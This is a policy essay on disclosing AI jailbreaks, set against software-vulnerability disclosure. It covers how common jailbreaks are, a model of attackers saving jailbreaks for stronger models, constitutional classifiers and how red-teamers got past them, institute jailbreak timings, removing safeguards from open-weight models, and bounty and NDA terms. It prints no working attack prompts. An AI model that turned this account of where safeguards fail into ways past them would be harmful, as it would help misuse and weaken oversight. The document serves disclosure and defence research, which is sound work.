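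In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2014) argued that the benefit of fixing a flaw depends on how common flaws are. If they are sparse, each fix takes an exploit away from everyone, including adversaries who already have it. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese agencies will mostly find different ones, so fixing those the Americans find does little to hinder the Chinese. Schneier suspected that flaws are plentiful but still favoured disclosing almost all of them, because some are far easier to find than others and people searching at the same time tend to find the same ones. Heartbleed, for example, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other.

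Dan Geer, another security researcher, thought flaws were scarcer. In *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (2014), he proposed that the US government buy up the world's supply of flaws and have them fixed, which makes sense only if the supply can run low.

Rediscovery rates are evidence of how many flaws a program contains. Suppose two teams each find 100 flaws in the same program at random. They should have about ten in common if the program contains 1,000 flaws, and about one if it contains 10,000. A low overlap therefore suggests a large supply. The inference fails if the teams search in different ways or if the flaws are hard to find, so Ablon and Bogart concluded only that vulnerabilities are either dense or very hard to find.

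A third possibility is that repeated searching can clean up a specific program, such as Chrome, but the world adds new code, with new flaws, faster than anyone can examine it. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) argues for this view, and Geer and Callas (2017) raised the same possibility in *To Burn or Not to Burn*, a reply to RAND. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) goes further and concludes that any modern software in use always contains more undiscovered flaws. On the Errata view, a holder has to consider the particular program, because one more fix matters much more in a small, stable program that many people examine than in a sprawling one that changes every week.

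Geer and Callas also concluded that secret tools add to the danger for defenders only when they can do something other attackers' tools can't. If other attackers can already get into a system in a dozen ways, one more secret way in adds little danger. Holders tend to see it differently, because they value their whole collection and hate to give any of it up.

### What AI bug-finding does to the old rates

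Both 2017 studies describe a time when people searched for flaws slowly and by different methods. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the AI policy think tank IAPS, traces how fast that changed. An AI model first found a previously unknown vulnerability in 2024. Through most of 2025, such finds were reported in single or double digits. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which found more than 500 in open-source software. Two months later the company reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. For comparison, Herr and colleagues counted 2,679 vulnerabilities in nine years of records from four projects.

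As a result, several of the reasons for the long lifetimes RAND found look weaker. Ablon and Bogart suggested that private researchers and public bug hunters rarely found the same flaws because the former read code by hand while the latter often relied on automatic testing. If both now give the same code to the same few models, they are more likely to find the same ones. Vendors can also run a model over their own fifteen-year-old code and find flaws that someone has kept secret since 2015. An exploit's age used to be mild evidence that it would last, but a search like this covers old and new flaws alike.

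In the survival model, RAND's average life of 6.9 years corresponds to a risk of exposure of about 14.5 per cent a year (1 ÷ 6.9 ≈ 0.145). If AI tools tripled that risk, the average life would fall to 2.3 years. The tripling is only an illustration, because neither study has data from after 2017.

But finding more flaws doesn't necessarily mean finding the same ones. If software contains a vast number of flaws, two models could each find thousands and share few. IAPS thinks individual zero-days may lose strategic value as more people find the same ones, but it also expects states with enough computing power to look for new flaws in a target's software whenever they need them. A state that can do that has less reason to stockpile flaws, and disclosing any one flaw does less to limit its ability to attack.

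Disclosure has also become riskier in one respect. According to figures that IAPS cites, the average time from the publication of a flaw to a working attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. Hospitals and utilities still take weeks or months to install patches.

### How many jailbreaks there are to find

Nobody has tracked a collection of secret jailbreaks over the years, as RAND did with software exploits. The nearest evidence is about how many jailbreaks exist. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models (the most capable of their time) by combining simple techniques that were already public. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several large developers before release.

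Universal jailbreaks are clearly dense in those two models. In the software debate, density was a reason to expect few collisions, since two searchers would probably find different flaws. That is less reassuring with jailbreaks, because an attacker doesn't need to find the researcher's exact wording. Any universal jailbreak will get him most of what hers would, and anyone patient enough can build one by combining public techniques. She should ask how soon someone else will have an equally good one, and for these two models some people surely have one already.

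By Geer and Callas's reasoning, keeping such a jailbreak secret adds little to the danger and does little to protect other users. Reporting it also achieves little if the developer blocks only that one wording, but it achieves more if the fix covers the whole family of techniques behind it.

The same research found no comparable supply of jailbreaks in the other two models. Earlier in 2026, testers also broke GPT-5.5 within hours but found no universal jailbreak that beat Anthropic's defences. A universal jailbreak for a well-defended model is closer to one of BUSBY's exploits because it is hard to find, likely to stay secret for longer, and worth more to whoever has it. How much a report achieves therefore depends on which of these models the police in the researcher's city are using.

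How long an exploit stays secret also depends on who else is searching for it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Hobbyists search too, and many post their findings on X, which can end a secret overnight. Criminals who find the same jailbreak have good reason to keep quiet, so outsiders will undercount jailbreaks, as they do zero-days.

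### Transfer between models and versions

A software exploit normally works on one product, but some jailbreaks work on models from several developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider this common enough to want an outside body that would alert every affected company at once, though they give no figure for how often it happens. More people could rediscover a jailbreak of this kind, because someone attacking one company's chatbot may find the same method that a researcher found on another company's model.

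A jailbreak also has to survive new versions of the same model, and the evidence on whether jailbreaks do is mixed. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post from July 2026, reports that very common jailbreaks sometimes still work on new models. It also lists failure to transfer to a later model as one way a jailbreak can lose its value.

The software exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed said that most of their exploits stopped working because a vendor had rewritten the code for other reasons, and less often because someone else had rediscovered the flaw. The rewrite removed the flaw from the new version, often without anyone having noticed it, but the flaw remained in every old copy still in use. Retraining a model could also remove a jailbreak by accident. The jailbreak a researcher is keeping secret might then fail on the public product but still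 work on a police copy that is one version behind.

Ablon and Bogart called flaws in products that nobody maintains any more "immortal". Jailbreaks of an open-weight model that a police force downloaded once and never replaced would be immortal in this sense. Rediscovery would still matter, since other people could learn to use them, but no routine update would remove them.

### When an attacker gains by waiting

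Attackers have another reason to keep a jailbreak secret, one that applies only weakly to software exploits. Next year's model will be more capable, so a jailbreak that still works on it will be worth more. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* presents a small mathematical model of this incentive.

Suppose an attacker waits d months before using a jailbreak. Its half-life is h, which means that the chance that it still works halves every h months. After d months that chance is 2^(−d/h). Meanwhile AI capabilities double every t months, and the model assumes that each doubling adds one unit to what the jailbreak is worth. A jailbreak worth 1 today is worth 2 after one doubling and 3 after two, or 1 + d/t after d months. Multiplying the chance by the value gives the expected payoff:

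U(d) = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t)

Waiting lowers the first factor and raises the second. The payoff peaks where one more day of waiting loses as much as it gains, and calculus locates that point by setting the derivative to zero:

1/t = (ln 2 / h) × (1 + d/t)

Solving for d gives a best delay of h/ln 2 − t, where ln 2 is about 0.693. If the result is negative, the attacker should act at once, so the full answer is max(0, h/ln 2 − t).

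The post uses 4.3 months for t. The length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles roughly that often, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The table shows the results for several half-lives.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works by then | Expected payoff (immediate use = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | almost none | about 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
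| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

If a jailbreak's half-life is below about three months (4.3 × 0.693), the attacker gains nothing by waiting. If the half-life is a year, the attacker should wait about 13 months, even though the jailbreak will more likely than not have stopped working by then, because if it still works it will be worth four times as much as it is now.

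If attackers reason this way, the attacks that developers see today are weaker than the ones some people could already carry out, and the safeguards look stronger than they are. The researcher also can't conclude from a lack of visible abuse that nobody else has her jailbreak, because someone may be saving it.

Everything in the table depends on h, the half-life, which nobody has measured. The post explores a range of values and, for comparison, cites RAND's median of about five years for software exploits. With a half-life of five years, the formula gives an attacker a wait of seven years, which is hard to believe for products that their makers replace several times a year. The half-life must also vary between jailbreaks. A combination of public tricks may last for weeks, and a method based on an unusual idea could last much longer. Using a jailbreak also shortens its life, as it does with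 a software exploit.

The assumption about value matters just as much. If a jailbreak's value doubled with every doubling of capability, instead of growing by one unit, the payoff would become 2^(d/t − d/h). With any half-life longer than 4.3 months, this keeps growing, and the attacker should wait forever. If the value levelled off because today's models are already good enough for a particular crime, he should act soon. The model shows the direction of each effect, but its dates are no more reliable than these guesses.

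A holder may instead want to protect people who are being monitored now. The police are reading posts this month, and a more capable model next year won't help someone they wrongly flag today. If the benefit to the people monitored doesn't grow with capability, the factor 1 + d/t drops out, leaving 2^(−d/h), which is highest at d = 0. Using the exploit immediately is also best if the benefit builds up month by month. With a half-life of 12 months, an exploit used today provides about 17 months of protection on average, and one first used a year from now provides half as much. The holder might still have a reason to wait for a particular danger, such as a crackdown around an election, but the delay would then depend on the date of that danger and not on METR's doubling time.

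Someone who finds a jailbreak also has a reason to report it if others may be saving the same one for a better model, because a fix by the developer would take it away from them too. The loss would be serious for an attacker with no other method, but slight for one who can assemble another from public techniques.

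## What a developer can repair after a jailbreak is reported

A correct software patch removes a bug from every computer that installs it, and ordinary users seldom notice a difference. A jailbreak has no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can instead retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, train the filter on the reported attack, watch the accounts of people who attack the model, or restrict who may use it. These repairs make a jailbreak less likely to work but don't rule it out, and most also stop some people who meant no harm. Software always has vulnerabilities too, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) points out, but they are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

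### Why a learned boundary keeps its errors

People can phrase a request in practically unlimited ways, so the model must handle nearly every real request by generalising from similar training examples. This works well for ordinary users, whose requests mostly resemble the examples, but an attacker searches for requests that don't. Zou and Hausenloy (2025), in *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?*, compare this to a program that has learned to recognise an orange from very specific patterns in a picture. If someone changes a few pixels, the program may call the orange a banana.

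In some subjects, no boundary could perfectly separate harmless requests from harmful ones, because the two can have identical wording. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. A question about growing it could therefore come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone building a weapon.

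A safeguard classifier typically scores how harmful each exchange looks, and the developer sets the threshold above which it blocks. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Better training can reduce both kinds of error, but moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band its "safety margin". It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A weak jailbreak may therefore get only the harmless requests inside the margin past the classifier, and none of the dangerous ones beyond it.

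Small error rates matter more when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past a filter, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, since a wording that failed once will often fail again, but a patient attacker can vary the wording and learn from the failures. A correct software patch, by contrast, blocks every attempt to exploit the bug it fixes.

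### Retraining the model

The most direct repair is to train the model to refuse the reported attack and others like it. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in July, had refused 59 per cent. The improvement also held over longer tasks, according to OpenAI's safety overview. But it came with a new model, so anyone still using GPT-5.6 Sol did not get it.

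Retraining can also make a model less reliable at refusing dangerous requests, because developers are trying to reduce unnecessary refusals at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results on difficult biology test questions, put to the model without its filters. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1 per cent of harmless requests, down from 8.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, but it gave unsafe answers to 5.7 per cent of the most dangerous requests, up from 4.2 per cent.

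Developers can't rely on models becoming harder to jailbreak as they become more capable. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies (2025) presented data from an attack competition the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan. Models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attack. Davies attributed most of the recent improvement in resistance to developers' spending on defences, such as extra training and separate classifiers.

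### Putting classifiers around the model

A developer can change a classifier without retraining the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built its first ones. The team wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, and had a language model produce examples of each. It made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, then trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen replies. The reply classifier scores the text as the model produces it and can stop an answer partway through. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers.

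Anthropic tested two versions in different ways. It invited 405 people to try to make a prototype answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with bounties of up to $15,000. About 183 took an active part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. Nobody found a single jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

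The second version was practical because it raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The developers had kept some of these attacks out of its training, but the set was still fixed.

Anthropic then opened a protected model to the public for a week in February 2025. Zou and Hausenloy report that after five days, four participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The public used new attacks, whereas the 4.4 per cent figure had measured resistance to a prepared set.

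Further testing showed that attackers could exploit the split between the two classifiers, because the reply classifier did not see the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads each reply together with the request. They then reduced the computation required in two steps. The final version quickly checks the main model's internal activity during every exchange and sends only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 per cent, to a larger classifier.

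The table compares the four designs. In it, "serious flaw" means an attack that got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Attack attempts | Serious flaws found | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
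| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version, January 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak, which here means one that gets all eight questions answered. The cost saving is clearly large. The security gain over the two previous designs is less certain because it is estimated from a single flaw, and 198,000 attempts would have turned up one or two flaws at the two-stage system's rate.

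A bounty result also depends on who takes part. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and considerable effort. CNAS reports that in February 2026 the UK institute developed a stronger automated attack that needs no access to a model's internal parameters. Anthropic's January result therefore doesn't show how well the same defences would work against later methods.

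Some jailbreaks also make a model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4, which normally answered 74.2 per cent of a set of hard science questions correctly. Its score fell to 49 per cent with one and to 32.3 per cent with the other. Defenders can't count on this effect, though. The best universal jailbreak that OpenAI found in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol barely affected the model's score on cybersecurity tasks, which was 83.0 per cent with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it.

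OpenAI also screens conversations in stages. In its tests on difficult examples, GPT-5.6's screening system caught 94.8 per cent of high-risk biology cases and 80.6 per cent of high-risk cybersecurity cases. The company says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but also interfere with some harmless work. Users can retry blocked requests on a less capable model.

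All these results concern weapons and cyberattacks, not surveillance. Anthropic told the trade news site SecurityWeek in June 2026 that getting past a model's refusals does not disable the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses, such as bioweapons. A request to pick out government critics from a list of posts involves neither weapons nor cyberattacks, so if the model has learned to refuse it at all, that refusal may be the only safeguard. Davies said that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A developer that receives the researcher's report may therefore thoroughly repair the model's handling of weapons requests but do much less about the kind of request a police force would make.

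### How long the defences have held against the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute has tested models from most of the leading developers, and Davies said that by December 2025 it had jailbroken every model it had tried. He measured progress by how long this took, which he called a rough measure. One model took about ten minutes to jailbreak with an attack that was already public, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* bases its figure of a 40-fold rise in expert effort on this comparison. The improvement was uneven across providers, with some of the latest models at the time taking about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

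The 2026 results don't continue the upward trend. In April, the institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI changed its safeguards several times in response, but its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. In June, according to CNAS, the institute jailbroke Claude Fable 5 within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer tasks that the model carries out by itself. At the end of that month, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In July, OpenAI reported that the institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours.

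These times don't directly show how long an ordinary attacker would need. For GPT-5.6, the institute could see the monitoring model's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and each classifier's output, none of which an outsider sees. The institute had also improved its methods since 2025, so the defences that a skilled team got past in six hours in April 2026 may have been stronger than those that took seven hours in 2025. Still, a police force's technical contractor or a determined criminal group could put in many times that effort.

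### Repairing a reported attack, and the dispute with Google

A developer that already runs a classifier can use a report quickly. The developer has a language model write many variations on the few examples in the report, adds these to the training data and retrains the classifier. Sharma and colleagues did something similar before they had any reports, by giving a language model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and asking it for new attacks.

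The Fable 5 episode in June 2026 shows how quickly a developer can fix a reported jailbreak. The Commerce Department issued its order on June 12, after officials learned that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic trained a new classifier, and the government lifted the order 18 days later, on June 30. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for this. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This was probably an easy case, because the jailbreak was narrow. All the other models Anthropic tried, including weaker ones, could write the same demonstration.

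OpenAI repaired a broader attack before it released GPT-5.6. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one got past all the safeguards on 10 per cent of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, and after further repairs it succeeded on none. Four private testing organisations also attacked the system from June 3, and OpenAI addressed everything they found before the launch in July.

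According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, one reason Google gives for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks is that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

The two sides seem to mean different things by "fixing". Google is right about the underlying weakness, since nobody has trained a model whose boundary has no errors. But a developer can block a reported attack within weeks without removing that weakness, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. The fact that the problem is long-term is therefore a poor reason to turn reports away.

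It is harder to tell how far a quick repair extends beyond the reported attack. Anthropic's 99 per cent applies to one technique, and OpenAI's drop from 10 per cent to zero applies to one jailbreak. OpenAI also worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the UK institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones, which suggests that the repairs had not blocked the whole class.

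Anthropic made progress against a whole class of jailbreaks when it began to screen requests and replies together, which roughly halved the rate of serious flaws. But this took a new design, which Anthropic published a year after the first classifiers. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks also allows for some that exploit a fundamental capability of the model and will take a long time to patch. The evidence therefore supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave on speed, but it gives less support to the claim that a few examples will usually block a class permanently, if that is what they mean. A report that explains the technique and gives several varied examples should help more than one with a single prompt, because it gives the classifier more to generalise from.

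A developer can also make a quick, crude repair and refine it later. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It then spent several weeks rewriting the biology classifier's constitution with expert advice, and retrained the classifier. During those weeks, much of the burden of the safeguard fell on students and doctors with ordinary questions. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that about 85 per cent fewer biology conversations were being passed to a weaker model.

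### Watching accounts and limiting access

Developers can also act against the person who uses a jailbreak. OpenAI's systems flag accounts whose activity crosses risk thresholds for automated and sometimes human review. The company can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, or suspend it. None of this requires new training, so it can take effect quickly, and it works even when the classifier misses some attempts. Suspension also makes it harder to succeed through repetition, because it limits how many attempts an attacker can make from one account. But attackers can open new accounts, and OpenAI calls account enforcement a "coarse tool" that may catch people doing useful defensive work.

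Many people reach a model through another company's product, so one business account may carry the requests of thousands of users. These businesses can attach an identifier to each user, which allows OpenAI to act against one user without cutting off the rest. But if a police officer uses a published jailbreak to get a forbidden analysis, the developer has to notice that request among the department's legitimate ones, and then decide whether to discipline a paying government customer.

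Developers can reserve a model's most dangerous abilities for people whose identity or organisation they have checked. OpenAI does this for some cybersecurity and biology work. Anthropic releases the same underlying model in two forms. In September 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), these were Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards. Such limits protect the reserved abilities from most jailbreakers, but also deny them to every legitimate user who hasn't been checked. The extreme version is to switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, which blocked all harmless requests as well as every jailbreak.

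Identity checks may do little for the people a state monitors with an AI system. A government agency is the kind of customer most likely to pass the checks, and it may receive a version of the system with fewer safeguards as a result.

### Delays in software repair

Software patches are more reliable and complete than these repairs, but they can take longer to reach users. Someone has to write each patch first, and the people who maintain the software may not be able to keep up now that AI models find flaws by the thousand. A finished patch protects only the computers that install it, which is why WannaCry could spread two months after Microsoft had released one. When a developer hosts its own model, it can change a classifier on its servers and the change covers everyone who uses the model there, but it loses this advantage once the model runs on somebody else's computers.

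### Copies that a repair may not reach

An agency that uses a hosted model through a vendor will often get the developer's repair automatically, but it may get it later than the public does. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, it began with its own products and promised to follow on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as quickly as possible. An agency's contract may also give it different filters, in which case a repair to the public ones might not apply.

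Some customers keep using an old version of a model because they have tested it and don't want its behaviour to change. If that version runs on the developer's servers, the developer can still put a new classifier around it and monitor the accounts that use it, but the model's own refusals stay as they were. If it runs on the customer's hardware, the developer can change nothing until the customer installs an update.

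Jailbreaks are also harder to repair on isolated government networks. An installation with no internet connection can't send conversations to a classifier on the developer's servers, so any classifier has to run inside the network, where it too will become outdated. The developer can't watch for attacks there unless the agency shares its logs. To repair a jailbreak, the developer has to deliver a new model or classifier, which security staff may want to test before installing. The agency might do all this promptly, but an outside researcher who reported the jailbreak would have no way of knowing.

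Repairs are weakest for open-weight models. The developer can publish a better version, but it can't take back copies people have already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can run it without filters. Zou and Hausenloy mention researchers who removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 for $200 without damaging the model's general abilities.

Many open-weight models have weak safeguards even before anyone tampers with them. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them for the technology company Cisco, using one AI model to attack and another to judge the results. Single-message attacks succeeded between 6 and 22 per cent of the time. Attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 26 per cent of the time against the most resistant model, a small one from Google, and 93 per cent against Mistral Large 2. The judging model may have made mistakes, but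 mistakes alone are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Chang and colleagues note that companies such as Meta and Mistral often leave further protection to whoever deploys the model.

A police force that runs an open-weight model doesn't need a jailbreak to get past the model's refusals, because it can remove them. An exploit of such a model matters mainly to outsiders who want to influence how it assesses their posts. The police or their contractor would have to fix the flaw by adding a filter or replacing the model, so reporting the exploit to the original developer would achieve little unless the developer also warned them.

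Open-weight models also limit what repairs to closed models can achieve. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, even a perfect repair keeps a closed model's cyber abilities from a determined attacker for only several months. After that, he can download an open-weight model with similar abilities and remove its safeguards.

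The table sets out how these differences affect a jailbreak that someone has reported to the developer.

| Where the model runs | What the developer can change | When the repair takes effect | What may still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product on the developer's servers | The model, classifiers, accounts and access | Within weeks for a reported attack; longer for a whole class | Variations on the attack, and requests that no classifier covers |
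| Agency system that uses the same hosted model | The same, unless the contract provides for different safeguards | Often with the public product, sometimes later | The same, plus anything the agency's own version permits |
| Old version on the developer's servers | Classifiers, accounts and access, but not the old model itself | Soon after the developer updates the classifiers | Attacks that only the model's own refusals could stop |
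| Copy on an isolated government network | Only what the agency agrees to install | At the agency's next update | The reported jailbreak, until that update |
| Downloaded open-weight copy | Nothing in the existing copy | When the operator replaces it or adds a filter, if ever | The reported jailbreak, indefinitely |

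## What happens when a jailbreak is reported

Developers find some jailbreaks through their own testing and depend on outsiders to tell them about others. An outsider who wants to report one may discover that the company has no form for reporting it, or that using the form means promising to stay silent. If she goes to a government or publishes instead, she can put more pressure on the developer, but she has much less say in what happens next.

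### Which companies accept reports

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Policies accepted reports of adversarial examples 80 per cent of the time and prompt injection 71 per cent, but jailbreaks only 27 per cent.

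The difference probably comes from how companies define a security flaw. A prompt injection that leaks a customer's data breaks a familiar security rule, even if the method is new. A jailbreak usually only makes the model write something the company doesn't want it to, and many companies treat that as a content problem. So a trick that changes how a police system reads a post is more likely to count as a reportable flaw than the researcher's jailbreak.

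Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups. They called 46 proactive, mostly model developers that specify which AI reports they accept. Another 115, typically makers of generative AI apps, had a reporting channel but didn't mention AI flaws. The remaining 103, many of them data-science companies, either rejected AI reports or had no channel. A firm that sells social-media analysis to police may well resemble this last group. If it does, the researcher could report only to the developer of the underlying model.

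Even among the largest developers, most don't accept jailbreak reports. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed these developers in August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) explicitly excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had. Google relies on reporting tools inside its products, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. Users can give a reply a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement and can't describe the jailbreak method. They can also fill in a legal complaint form, where Google warns that it may take no action.

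Barton-Cooper had already reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, using the email address that its bounty programme gives for problems with its models. He attached screenshots of several seriously harmful replies, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

This is one report to one company, and xAI may have acted on it without telling him, but to the reporter a silent repair looks the same as no repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence, because a written record of a known danger could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. That gives developers a motive to ignore reports, but an understaffed safety team would also leave them unanswered. AI companies were also slow to respond before chatbots became common. Piao and colleagues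 recall that an earlier research team received little response when it reported an invisible text-encoding attack on several commercial language systems, and that most of the providers did not fix the problem at the time.

### What the confidentiality terms forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement before taking part. Under OpenAI's terms, the agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Participants in Anthropic's programme may not disclose any jailbreak outside it without the company's express consent, even after the company has fixed the jailbreak.

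These agreements protect the public while the jailbreak still works, since a leak could give it to someone who wants a weapon. Once the company fixes the model, that reason mostly disappears, although some of the model's answers may remain too dangerous to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements then protect the company's reputation more than public safety. Coordinated disclosure in software security traditionally required only a few months of silence, during which the finder could privately warn other affected parties.

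The terms also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. They contain no general exception for telling a government, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave want one added. If the researcher in the police case signed, she might never be allowed to tell a court, a regulator or the people whose posts the police read, even if the police kept using a vulnerable version for years.

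Some researchers refuse to sign nondisclosure agreements. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected that participants whose submissions OpenAI rejected would have no recourse and would still have to keep quiet. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

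Anthropic's newer HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 has much looser terms. Anyone can submit a finding without an NDA. Researchers may publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers at any point. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. It announced the programme at the end of June 2026, after the US government forced the model offline over a cyber jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the programme's openness to that pressure. They point out that Anthropic's programme for weapons jailbreaks, where the danger is at least as great, is still closed.

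A finding that concerned only surveillance would fit neither programme. But the researcher's wording works on nearly any forbidden request. If the police use Fable 5, she could demonstrate the wording on a hacking request and submit it as a cyber jailbreak. Anthropic would then assess it, and might fix it, as a cyber problem.

### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

Developers grade the reports they receive, usually by criteria they don't publish. They also like to announce that their models have withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to rate successful attacks as less serious. Gleave and Barton-Cooper write that even when a report comes from FAR.AI, Gleave's organization, the companies dispute its severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee to act on it.

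Anthropic has published a draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a common scale that scores a jailbreak on four axes. It developed the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools he already has? | Weaker models or ordinary tools can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds experts up |
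| Breadth | How many different attacks does it help with? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works across many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into a real attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

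The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 without further scoring. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it because no quick repair exists, for example, or because the model has revealed one very dangerous flaw in widely used software.

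A jailbreak's capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds the Log4Shell flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could have found the flaw then. Every scanner detects it today, so the same answer from the model now scores zero for capability gain.

The score also depends on what the reporter does. A jailbreak gets the lowest mark for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the highest once it is public. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it means that a discreet researcher may get a less urgent response than one who has just posted the same jailbreak online.

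The scale is for cyberattacks, so it also doesn't measure most of what worries the people under surveillance. A jailbreak that got a model to identify a city's government critics would rate CJS-0 because it would not help anyone hack a computer.

### One form for several recipients

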